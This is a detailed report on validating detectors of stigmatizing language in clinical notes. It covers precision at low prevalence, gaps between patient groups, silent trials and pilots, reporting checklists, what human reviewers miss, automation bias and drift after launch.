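The top line is the share of all notes that the detector flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly.

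Sethi and colleagues published accuracy and macro F1 but not precision, so the precision figures below are estimates derived from those scores. Both outside sets contain the same 2,072 stigmatizing notes, so sensitivity is identical in both. A sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 98.75% reproduce both macro F1 scores.

| | Balanced set | All outside notes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notes labelled stigmatizing | 2,072 | 2,072 |
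| Other notes | 2,072 | 286,058 |
| Correct flags (estimate) | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| Wrong flags (estimate) | 26 | 3,580 |
| Precision (estimate) | 99% | 36% |
| Macro F1 (published) | 0.978 | 0.759 |

The model has the same error rates in both columns, but the full set in the right-hand column has 138 times as many harmless notes, and so about 138 times as many wrong flags. Roughly one flag in three is right in the full set. This estimate barely depends on the assumed sensitivity: it is 36% at 98% sensitivity and 39% at 80%. It does depend on the labels, because if the keyword search missed some stigmatizing notes, some of the 3,580 flags counted as wrong are right.

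Accuracy hides this, as in the invented example of 10,000 notes. On the full Wisconsin set, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.3% accurate, compared with about 98.7% for the fine-tuned model at the estimated rates.

The same arithmetic gives the specificity a detector needs. If it catches 95% of the 2,072 stigmatizing notes, it makes 1,968 correct flags. For half of all flags to be right, it can wrongly flag at most 1,968 of the 286,058 other notes, or 0.69%, so its specificity must be at least about 99.3%. For four flags in five to be right, specificity must be at least about 99.8%. A small test can't measure specificity this precisely. Among 200 harmless notes, a detector with 98.75% specificity would make two or three mistakes on average, and one with 99.3% would make one or two. A hospital therefore needs thousands of harmless notes in its test. Fortunately, these are easier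 to find than stigmatizing ones.

A tool that is right about one flagged note in three is very useful to a reviewer looking for stigmatizing notes in a stored collection. In the Wisconsin collection, the reviewer would find one in every 139 notes read at random, compared with one in every three flagged notes. For a doctor finishing notes at the end of a shift, two out of three alerts would be mistaken, and the doctor may soon stop reading them.

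To raise precision, Sethi and colleagues suggest retraining their model on a realistic mix of notes, because they think training on equal numbers of stigmatizing and other notes made it flag too many. A hospital could also raise the probability threshold for a flag, which would reduce false alarms but also sensitivity. Or it could run the detector only where stigmatizing language is common. In Weiner and colleagues' study of patients with substance-related diagnoses, 18.4% of notes contained stigmatizing terms. At that prevalence, the Wisconsin error rates would give a precision of about 95%. The real figure would probably be lower, because notes about substance use contain more harmless phrases that a detector can mistake for stigmatizing ones.

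### Scores for each group of patients

An overall score can hide the fact that a detector works worse for some patients than for others. This is especially dangerous when the hospital plans to use the flags to compare how clinicians write about different groups.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 10,000 notes, of which 72 are stigmatizing. A detector has 97% sensitivity for both groups, but its specificity is 98.75% for the first and 98% for the second. It would flag about 194 notes in the first group and 268 in the second. A report would show 38% more flags for the second group, although stigmatizing notes are equally common in both.

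*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, by a University of Toronto team, reports one of the few checks of this kind, though its main purpose was to find out how well prompting works when a hospital has few labelled examples. The team tested five openly available LLMs on Boston sentences that all contained a listed term. When a prompt simply asked whether the sentence conveyed stigma, the LLMs averaged 69.4% accuracy and an F1 of 0.746. That is poor, because 64% of the sentences were stigmatizing, so flagging every one would have given 64% accuracy and an F1 of 0.78.

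A better prompt described five typical features of stigmatizing language, such as questioning the patient's credibility, and named the word to judge. It raised average accuracy to 80.7%. With 32 labelled sentences added to this prompt, Llama 3 reached an F1 of 0.901. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.931 after fine-tuning on 3,543 sentences. For a hospital without the staff to label thousands of sentences, the slightly lower score is worth accepting because the prompt needs far less labelling.

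The kind of error differed, however. Llama 3's sensitivity was 0.030 higher, but its precision was 0.086 lower. The lower precision would matter more on a hospital's full set of notes, where the great majority are harmless. The prompted LLMs also answered only yes or no, without a probability, so a hospital could not raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, as it could with RoBERTa.

The Toronto team checked fairness by comparing sensitivity, false-positive rate and F1 across sex, four age bands and five race categories, and recording the largest gap for each model. Among the fine-tuned models, the largest gap in sensitivity averaged 3.7 percentage points for sex, 7.7 for age and 4.6 for race. RoBERTa, which had the best overall score, had the biggest single gap, 10.8 points for age. For prompted LLMs, the gaps averaged no more than 1.3 points on any of the three. The team's explanation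 is that fine-tuned models learn from training data in which some groups are scarce, while a prompted LLM depends much less on those data.

That is plausible, but the samples are too small to confirm it. Only 125 of the 5,043 sentences were about Asian patients, and 69 of those were stigmatizing. The team repeated the test on ten random splits, but all ten drew on the same 69 sentences, each of which is 1.4% of that set. Differences of about one point between groups could easily be due to chance. The check also left out income, education and where patients lived.

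Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, found larger gaps between patient groups. They labelled 754 notes from Boston, about half of which concerned transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients. Their definition of stigmatizing language included misgendering, such as writing "he" about a woman whose note says she is transgender. The best detector classified 83% of the test notes correctly. It wrongly flagged 7 of the 27 non-stigmatizing notes about gender-expansive patients (26%) and 6 of the 59 about other patients (10%). BERT, a common baseline model, wrongly flagged 14 of the 27 and 5 of the 59, a gap of 43 percentage points.

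A hospital that looked only at precision would have missed this. The best detector's flags were right more often for gender-expansive patients (83%) than for other patients (74%) because 62% of the notes about gender-expansive patients were stigmatizing. Reports for each group should therefore include sensitivity and specificity as well as precision.

Xue and colleagues then set a separate flagging threshold for each group, which reduced the gap in false-positive rates from 15.8 to 6.7 points with no loss of accuracy. The gap had also been only 3.7 points when they left misgendering out of the definition. The smaller group had 27 harmless notes, so one changed label moves its false-positive rate by nearly four points. These figures are therefore a reason to check for gaps elsewhere, but a poor guide to their size.

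Sethi and colleagues give no results by patient group. In their balanced external set of 4,144 notes, 88% were about White patients and 5% (208 notes) were about Black patients. A hospital with a different mix of patients can't infer much from the results on that set. It would have to label extra notes from its smaller patient groups until each had enough stigmatizing and harmless examples to give a stable score.

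### Silent mode

In silent mode, the detector reads notes as clinicians write them and logs its flags where nobody in the clinic sees them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (2026) gives the main advantage as testing the tool on the real mix of cases and in the real workflow. For a detector, this includes new templates, half-finished drafts, copied-forward paragraphs and notes that arrive late or with text missing. Staff can also measure the detector's speed. The fine-tuned model took 4.8 seconds per note in Sethi and colleagues' tests, which is fine for one draft, but reading the 288,130 Wisconsin notes one at a time would take 16 days.

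Many medical tools can be tested in silent mode, with their output hidden from clinicians, by comparing their predictions with what later happens. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports such a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions of children with heart conditions over six months in 2024. A detector of stigmatizing language has no equivalent of a discharge date, so someone has to read the notes to check its results.

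Estimating a detector's precision takes much less reading than estimating its sensitivity. For precision, reviewers can read a few hundred flagged notes; with 300 notes and a precision near 36%, the margin of error is about five points. For sensitivity, they must find the stigmatizing notes that the detector missed among hundreds of thousands of unflagged ones. If they read 1,000 unflagged notes and find no stigmatizing language, the true rate of missed notes could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In the Wisconsin collection, that would mean about 850 missed notes and a sensitivity as low as 70%. Reviewers can use their time better by concentrating on unflagged notes that are likely to contain stigmatizing language, such as those with a listed term or those the detector nearly flagged.

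The reviewers should also judge notes without knowing whether the detector flagged them. Otherwise they may lean towards its answer, and the measured precision will be too high.

There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers have given these trials less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical evaluation. Adelaide University's announcement of the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), reports huge variation in how teams conduct silent trials and what they measure. According to the Australian eye-care magazine mivision, Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its lead, Associate Professor McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

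There appears to be no published silent-mode test of a tool that detects stigmatizing language. A hospital could fill this gap by running one and publishing the number of flags, how many were correct, and how many hours reviewers spent.

### Pilots and trials

A supervised pilot can show how clinicians respond to flags, which silent mode can't. A small group of clinicians sees the output and decides whether to use it, while staff record what the clinicians accept, edit and reject. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) identifies this behavior and changes in workload as the evidence such a pilot produces.

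Many hospitals have tried LLMs that draft replies to patients' messages, and their experience shows why the stage matters, because scores on stored messages would not have predicted the results of live use. In tests, reviewers often rated the drafts as highly as clinicians' own replies, and sometimes higher. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in live pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the tool had lightened their load.

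A pilot of a detector can show whether clinicians change the flagged phrase, dismiss the alert or work around it. The Toronto team warns that clinicians who feel watched may leave out clinically relevant details to avoid a flag. A pilot should therefore compare notes before and after editing for lost information as well as kinder wording.

*AI as an intervention* (2025) distinguishes silent trials, which measure how a model behaves under live conditions, from randomized trials, which can measure how using it affects patients. For note-monitoring tools, randomizing individual notes would be a mistake, because a doctor who learns from an alert on one note will probably write the next one differently, even if it is a control note. It is better to randomize clinicians or whole wards.

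The choice of outcome is just as important. If the trial counts stigmatizing phrases with the same detector that issues the alerts, clinicians can lower the count by learning to avoid the words that trigger it, for example by replacing "claims" with a skeptical phrase that the detector doesn't flag. People who do not know which group a note came from, including patients, should judge the wording. A more ambitious trial would also measure care, such as how quickly patients in pain received treatment. Goddu and colleagues' experiment with trainees suggests that the wording of notes may affect care.

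No such trial of a detector seems to have been published, though related tools are already in use. Stanford's *Best Practices for Patient Centered Communication and Documentation* (2026), a talk announcement, describes a pilot of a text assistant in Stanford's Epic record software that suggests patient-centered wording as clinicians write, but gives no results. *CHOP goes live with Epic’s generative AI text tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Children's Hospital of Philadelphia has started using Epic's own AI Text Assistant. An executive there said it helps reduce stigmatizing language, which describes the tool's purpose but is not evidence that it works. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* (2025), the protocol for the ENGAGE project, sets out plans to interview home-care nurses and patients about terms to avoid, test algorithms on stored notes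 and build a system that replaces the wording.

Some uses need much less validation. At Stanford, about 7% of the most-used note templates contained outdated language, and those templates were used in more than 23,000 notes. A person can read and fix every one of those templates without relying on a detector to classify individual notes correctly. In New York, Gogia and colleagues similarly used their word list to find the kinds of notes and patients for which changing templates and training staff would help most. Their count was rough but good enough for choosing where to start.

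### Reporting guidelines

Hospitals usually rely on other people's studies for the early stages of validation, so it matters what those studies report. Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should include in a paper. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing checklist for prediction models to cover LLMs. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every study. It emphasizes transparency, human oversight and performance measures suited to the task. According to the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of such guidelines, it covers studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate an LLM. Most studies of LLM detectors therefore fall within its scope.

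DECIDE-AI covers a later stage, the first small studies in which clinicians see an AI tool's advice. The heart-rhythm review applies it to usability, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), how often clinicians override the tool, how often the tool declines to answer, and unintended effects on the workflow. In a detector pilot, the measures would include how many alerts each clinician dismissed and how many minutes each alert added to the time spent on a note. Two other guidelines cover randomized trials, SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for reports.

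Many LLM studies fall short of reporting checklists. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) assessed 23 kidney medicine studies against the TRIPOD-LLM checklist. The studies often omitted details of their prompts and models, and few addressed fairness or how the tool would be used in practice.

Sethi and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, which three of them, Afshar, Dligach and Miller, had helped write. Their detailed reporting lets a reader see how the keyword search shaped the labels and work out roughly how many flags were wrong. A hospital considering such a detector should still ask the supplier how many correct and incorrect flags to expect at the hospital's own prevalence, broken down by patient group and type of note, because the paper doesn't report these numbers.

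## What human review can and cannot catch

Even a detector that does well in validation will make mistakes. The usual safeguard is to have a person check its output, but whether that makes the detector safe to use depends on what the reviewer can see and what they can do about mistakes.

### Three forms of review

The author of a note can review each flag. For example, if a resident writes that a patient "claims" he never got the appointment letter and the detector flags the word, the resident can change it to "says" or dismiss the flag. Authors were in the room, so they know things that no other reviewer knows. But they are judging their own wording, and they tend to look only at what the detector flags.

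An expert can audit the detector by reading a sample of notes, perhaps a few hundred each month, some flagged and some not, and comparing their own labels with the detector's. The hospital can use the results to estimate the detector's error rate, but the audit doesn't catch individual errors in the thousands of notes outside the sample.

A committee reviews audit results, complaints and how often clinicians dismiss flags. It can raise the threshold for a flag, withdraw the tool from one ward or switch it off everywhere, but it can only react to problems that someone has measured.

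The claim that a tool is safe because a person checks its output assumes that the reviewer sees the errors, can recognize them, has time to look, does not defer to the machine, and can overrule it. Much of the evidence on these assumptions comes from other clinical tools.

### Errors that carry no flag

Note authors who respond to flags see the detector's false alarms but not its misses. If the detector fails to flag "he insists he only had two beers", the author gets no alert. An expert who audits only flagged notes also won't see the notes that the detector should have flagged but didn't.

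The remedy is to read unflagged notes too, but a small sample with no stigmatizing language proves as little here as it does in silent mode. Suppose a hospital's clinicians write 10,000 notes a month, of which 72 are stigmatizing, matching the 0.72% prevalence in the Wisconsin notes that Sethi and colleagues used. The detector flags 200 notes. An expert reads a random sample of 500 of the other 9,800 and finds no stigmatizing language.

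If a share r of the unflagged notes is stigmatizing, the chance that 500 random ones are all clean is (1 − r)^500, which is about 5% when r is 0.6%. A clean audit therefore lets the expert rule out only rates above 0.6% at 95% confidence. Since 0.6% of the 9,800 unflagged notes is 59 notes, the detector could miss 59 of the 72 stigmatizing notes and the audit could still find none.

The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean notes. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 notes, or 100 hours of reading at two minutes each, and still allows for about ten misses. Reading the flagged notes also helps. If the expert confirms 70 of the 200 flags, the detector's sensitivity would be 54% (70 of 129) even with 59 misses, and the hospital would learn that its prevalence was higher than it thought.

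*When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital chose notes to test an LLM that extracts patients' social needs, such as housing or food. An LLM first estimated the probability that each note mentioned a given need. The team then sampled each note with that probability, or with a minimum probability (for example, 0.05) if the estimate was lower, so that people also read some notes the model had rated as irrelevant.

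A hospital could sample its detector's near misses in the same way. If 300 of the 9,800 unflagged notes had a score of 0.3 and the rest had the minimum of 0.05, the expert would read about 90 of the near misses and 475 of the others. This finds borderline errors quickly but does little to find those the detector is confident about. Even if all 475 of the other notes are clean, the upper limit on that group's error rate is still about 0.6%.

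Patients can also help find what the detector misses. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (2026) compared a program that reads notes for social needs with what patients reported in surveys. The program agreed more consistently with patients who reported no problem than with those who reported one, and its sensitivity was too low for finding people in need. Some of those needs were probably never in the notes, whereas stigmatizing language is always in the text. A hospital could let patients mark offending passages when they read their notes online. Their reports would be a patchy sample, but they wouldn't depend on the detector or on the staff's idea of what is offensive.

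### What clinicians add when they edit

Reviewers who see a passage can catch a problem in it only if they recognize the problem. The best evidence comes from ambient AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note from it. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed.

Outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, tried two commercial AI scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025. Clinicians could insert up to four AI-written sections into a note (the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan) and edit them before signing. The researchers collected 98,331 pairs of draft and final sections, excluded those with empty final text, and searched the remaining 66,297 for 251 terms from published word lists.

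| | AI drafts | Final versions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sections with at least one listed term | 14,207 (21.4%) | 15,910 (24.0%) |
| Listed terms in total | 19,877 | 23,116 |
| Average length in words | 205.4 | 209.5 |

Clinicians removed 4,014 listed terms and added 7,253. Their edits removed every listed term from 2,371 sections and introduced listed terms into 4,074 sections that had none. The sections grew by only about four words on average, so extra length doesn't explain the increase in listed terms.

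This may be weaker evidence that human editors fail to correct the machine's drafts than it appears, because the program matched words without checking how clinicians used them. Its list, like the one for admission notes, includes some very ordinary words. "Control" alone made up 6,935 of the 19,877 hits in the drafts (35%), and "failure" ranked fourth.

Clinicians added the term "states" most often (1,176 times), followed by "apparently" (853). Experts disagree about whether "states" is stigmatizing. "Apparently" can cast doubt on a patient, but it can also mark something the clinician heard second-hand. Clinicians also added "declined" and "declines" a combined 887 times, and these words can be neutral, as in "declined the flu vaccine."

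The study's lists of the most common additions and removals make a rough recount possible:

| Terms left out of the count | Added | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 7,253 | 4,014 |
| Forms of "control" and "fail" | 5,370 | 2,537 |
| Also "states" and "apparently" | 3,341 | about 2,470 |
| Also "declined" and "declines" | 2,454 | about 2,210 |

Ten words account for most of the gap. Some uses of them will have been stigmatizing in context, so the last row is not the true figure either. Clinicians still added the more pointed terms more often than they removed them. They added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and added "morbid obesity" 100 times and removed it 10 times. They added "poor historian" 11 times. It makes sense that clinicians add such judgments during editing, since a scribe works from what people say aloud and few doctors tell patients to their face that they are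 poor historians.

The study suggests that ordinary editing does not reduce stigmatizing language. It did not test how clinicians respond to flags, and it covered only one health system's outpatient clinics. It also excluded sections that clinicians deleted entirely, so it did not count any listed terms removed that way. Even so, a hospital shouldn't treat a doctor's signature on an AI draft as a review for stigmatizing language.

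About a quarter of the final sections that contained a listed term (4,074 of 15,910) came from AI drafts that had none. A detector run only on the draft, and not on the final section, would miss those additions.

Clinicians are much better at catching errors of fact. *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers had something to compare the text with. A doctor who examined a patient's left knee, for example, will notice a note about the right one. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot. An author's own doubt is even harder to spot in a note, because the author sees it as an accurate account of the visit.

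### What an expert found among the wrong flags

Specialists can recognize more than a note's author can, and their reviews can expose mistakes in the labels as well as in the detector. Sethi and colleagues reexamined flags they had counted as wrong, from both their fine-tuned model and the model prompted with addiction guidance. They asked each model to explain its flags, and an addiction specialist read the explanations.

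| Result of the review | Fine-tuned model | Prompted model |
|---|---:|---:|
| The flag was right and the label was wrong | 10 | 22 |
| Too sensitive, or not about substance use | 27 | 152 |
| The model reversed its answer | 45 | 1 |
| The explanation made no sense | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 93 | 186 |

About one in nine of the fine-tuned model's flags that were counted as wrong was correct, as was about one in eight of the prompted model's. The models caught some language, such as "drug-seeking behavior", that was not in the labeling guidance. If the same share held for the 3,580 wrong flags estimated for the Wisconsin notes, about 385 would be correct and precision would rise from 36% to about 43%, so most flags would still be false alarms.

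The specialist had also helped to label the notes, and read the models' reasoning before deciding. Someone who made the original labels may be inclined to defend them, while a fluent explanation may persuade them to agree with the models. A second specialist, working from the notes without the explanations, would have made the result more reliable.

When asked to explain why a note was stigmatizing, the fine-tuned model reversed its judgment in 45 of 93 cases. Nearly all of these flags were wrong, so the reversal usually brought it to the right answer. These results don't show whether it would be safe to ask about every flag and drop those the model reverses, because the researchers asked only about flags they had counted as wrong. If the model also reverses half of its correct flags, this filter would discard half of the stigmatizing notes the model had found.

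The prompted model was far more consistent, but it was usually wrong. It gave a readable explanation for 174 flags, and the specialist agreed with 22 of them. A clinician who accepted a flag because the explanation sounded sensible would have been misled about seven times in eight.

The same thing happens in diagnosis. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who got a biased answer from an LLM often failed to improve on their first answer or did worse. Seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, although the confidence intervals are very wide (an odds ratio of 54, with an interval from 7 to 6,921). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice and can increase their trust in it.

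A detector is more useful when it highlights the exact words and shows the part of the hospital's definition that they supposedly breach. The note's author can check both in a few seconds without trusting the model's account of itself.

### Time, and flags that nobody reads

AI tools are often promoted as saving time, but reviewing their output takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. For a doctor with 20 visits a day, that is an hour and a half of editing, even without a stigma detector. A researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns against leaving doctors "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes".

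How much work a detector adds depends mostly on how broad its definition is. At the error rates estimated for the Wisconsin notes, the fine-tuned model would flag one note in 52. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would see a flag every two or three days, and a correct one about every seven working days. That would not overwhelm a doctor, even if most of the flags were wrong.

A broad word list is worse. If the same doctor uses two AI-written sections per visit and the detector flags every term on Irvine's list, a rate of 24% means about ten flags a day, many of them for "control". This leads to alert fatigue, in which doctors who have seen too many unhelpful alerts start dismissing them unread, including the correct ones.

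The best recent numbers on how often people ignore AI output come from drafted replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, and those drafts gave staff more to read without helping anyone.

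Ignoring a draft has milder consequences than ignoring an alert, so we can't use the 19.4% figure to predict how many flags clinicians would act on. But a detector can make a similar mistake to producing output for every message. If it checks each autosaved version of a note, it will raise the same flag repeatedly while the doctor is still typing. Checking once, when the doctor is about to sign, avoids this and also covers what they have added to an AI draft.

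Hospitals can also try to tailor the output to each user. Dartmouth reports that adapting an AI system to how individual physicians communicate improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%. Tailoring makes sense for drafting messages but is dangerous for a detector. If the detector stops flagging whatever a doctor keeps dismissing, the doctor who writes "poor historian" most often will get the fewest flags for it.

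### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias could affect how clinicians review a detector's output in two ways. A clinician may accept a wrong flag and delete a statement of doubt that the next doctor needed to see. A clinician may also take a page without flags as proof that the note is fine and stop rereading it.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were staged, and a tool that is wrong 30% of the time would be unusual in a clinic, so the size of the drop may not carry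 over to practice.

Later experiments with LLMs had similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians worked through six invented cases. They were free to ignore the AI, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. One group received advice in which researchers had planted serious errors, and it scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group that received error-free advice. Most hospitals would give staff much less than 20 hours of training before launching a detector.

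Clinical experience seems to reduce automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation about breast imaging, the odds of this bias among more advanced residents were about a tenth of those among less advanced ones (odds ratio 0.09). The study had only 20 residents, so the exact figure means little, but the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed the same pattern. It is less clear what would count as experience with a stigma detector, since decades of medical practice may teach a doctor nothing about how patients read a word like "insists".

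Better design may reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks, along with a score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

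A detector could do the same by showing what share of its recent flags were correct ("about one in three this month") and by marking flags on which several models agree. I expect the first to be safer, since the hospital can calculate that share from its own audits.

 The models may share a blind spot, in which case they would agree on a wrong flag and the light would be green.

By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, found little sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from the notes of those whose patients had not. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Doctors with real patients may be harder to sway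 than volunteers with invented cases. But the trial looked for copying in general and did not plant errors, so it can't show whether the physicians would have caught one.

These experiments all concern clinical decisions, where a wrong answer can hurt someone and doctors have reason to resist it. They have less reason to resist changing "claims" to "says", so they may accept flags on wording even more readily.

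### The San Francisco tool and the power to overrule

Staff at San Francisco General review the output of a social needs tool as part of their normal work. The hospital's 23 inpatient social workers were spending more than 300 hours a week, about 13 hours each, reading old notes before they met patients. The tool reads the notes for them. Kothari and colleagues first planned a free-form summary, but that proved too hard to check, so they split it into 15 items such as housing, food and alcohol use. Each item comes with quotations from the notes and a colored mark showing whether people have validated it or the social worker needs to check it.

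According to *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026), the tool covered 22 kinds of need by December 2026. It also suggests services and helps fill in referral forms. Social workers review its assessments and suggestions before any recommendation reaches a patient.

The quotations make false statements easy to catch. If the tool lists a patient as homeless but the quotation is about his brother, the social worker will see the error at once. The quotations don't help anyone find a need that the tool missed, and a social worker who reads the summary instead of the chart loses the chance to find it there. Social workers can at least ask the patient, a check that the reader of a stigma flag doesn't have.

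The social workers could meet the developers for only an hour every few weeks and had no time to help validate the tool, so four clinicians, researchers and data scientists labelled 85 notes instead. The tool agreed with them 89% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another, although only about nine notes had more than one reader. Agreement was much lower on two items, the patient's contacts (72%) and the reason for the consultation (65%).

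The team also used a second LLM to judge the tool's answers, and it approved 99% and 92% of them on those same two items. This is a good reason to be careful with traffic-light ratings based on other models' judgments.

The reviewers' limits also changed what the tool looks for. The team replaced a separate item on violence between partners or family members with a broader one on safety concerns, because judging the original item took professional skills that the reviewers did not have. A hospital with a stigma detector could likewise leave out any category that its available reviewers can't judge, though using a broader label instead would give the reader less information.

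Finally, human review assumes that reviewers can overrule the tool. For a note's author, this means being able to sign the note with the flagged wording unchanged, without having to justify it in writing or having a supervisor count dismissals. Otherwise it is easiest to accept every flag, right or wrong.

For a committee, oversight means being able to switch the tool off, a power that some laws on high-risk AI also require. UCSF's *The Whole Person Care Navigator* (2025), a proposal to extend the San Francisco tool to the university's other hospitals, lists three possible reasons for discontinuing it: few people use it, users dislike it, or it keeps making mistakes. Setting these criteria before launch is good practice, because a tool is harder to stop once staff rely on it. But the proposal gives no numbers, and a committee that has to decide on the spot what counts as "persistent inaccuracies"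 will probably keep the tool running.

A hospital could write firmer rules for a detector, such as suspending its flags to authors if fewer than half are correct in two monthly audits in a row, or if an audit finds that authors are deleting clinical information to clear the flags. If a vendor runs the detector, the contract should let the hospital turn it off without the vendor's help.

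## Drift and other changes after launch

Drift is a change after launch in the notes, the meaning of words or the model that alters how well the tool works. It can make a good detector perform poorly without anyone deciding to change anything, so a committee that can switch the detector off needs to know when this has happened.

### Four things that can change

The notes themselves can change. *Words Matter*, an analysis of 300 encounters in mental health care, found judgmental wording such as "diet compliance" in templates and checklists. If a hospital adds that phrase to its standard progress note, a detector that treats "compliance" as blaming will flag thousands of notes within days, even though clinicians' attitudes toward patients haven't changed.

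Ambient AI scribes change notes in less visible ways. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe's notes were longer than the doctors' own in most sections but recorded fewer details of symptoms. Detectors that check a note piece by piece, as Sethi and colleagues' prompted models did, raise more false flags on longer notes. If such a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, a harmless note has about a 3% chance of a false flag if it has three pieces and about 6% if it has six.

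Prevalence can change even when individual notes are worded much as before. If a training course halved the share of stigmatizing notes from 0.72% to 0.36%, the same detector's precision would fall from 36% to 22% at the error rates estimated for the Wisconsin notes.

Accepted usage also changes. "Alcohol abuse" was still an official diagnosis when doctors wrote it in the Boston notes that Sethi and colleagues used. "Misuse", which New York's public hospitals now prefer, could also fall out of favor. When that happens, the right label for a note changes even though the note and the detector stay the same.

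Finally, the model or its settings can change. A vendor may replace the LLM behind a product, or someone in the IT department may edit the prompt. The name on the contract does not reliably show which version is in use. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" covered several successive versions, and that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

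Older work on medical AI concentrates on changes in the data. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, use "data shift" for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives, and "data drift" for a gradual one. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this approach suits LLMs poorly. A sepsis model trained on one hospital's patients will get worse as those patients change, but a general LLM was not trained on those patients. They expect its performance to vary with prompts, cultural shifts and the setting where people use it. This is a fair point about prompted detectors, but a fine-tuned detector is closer to the older kind of model, as the drop in Landi and colleagues' scores between hospitals shows.

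### One set of notes, twelve settings

The best evidence on settings comes from Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*. They ran two LLMs over the same 3,643 notes and varied only how they ran the models. The notes were about adults who had stayed at a large academic hospital for at least three days and suffered a complication there, such as a fall or a pressure ulcer. Two team members had independently labelled each note, and a third had settled disagreements. They labelled 1,783 notes as stigmatizing and 1,860 as not.

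The models were Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (3B) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (8B), neither fine-tuned. The prompt asked for a one-letter answer and did not define stigmatizing language. In half the runs, it also included six labelled examples, three of each class. The researchers tried three temperatures, for a total of 12 combinations of model, temperature, and prompt. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at a low setting the model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

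| Model | Examples | Temperature | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Notes flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B | Yes | 0.25 | 94.1% | 47.4% | 70.2% | 2,656 (73%) |
| 8B | Yes | 0.5 | 93.5% | 47.8% | 70.2% | 2,637 (72%) |
| 8B | Yes | 0.75 | 90.8% | 47.8% | 68.9% | 2,589 (71%) |
| 8B | No | 0.25 | 15.2% | 98.3% | 57.6% | 302 (8%) |
| 8B | No | 0.5 | 17.7% | 97.8% | 58.6% | 355 (10%) |
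| 8B | No | 0.75 | 18.2% | 97.4% | 58.7% | 373 (10%) |
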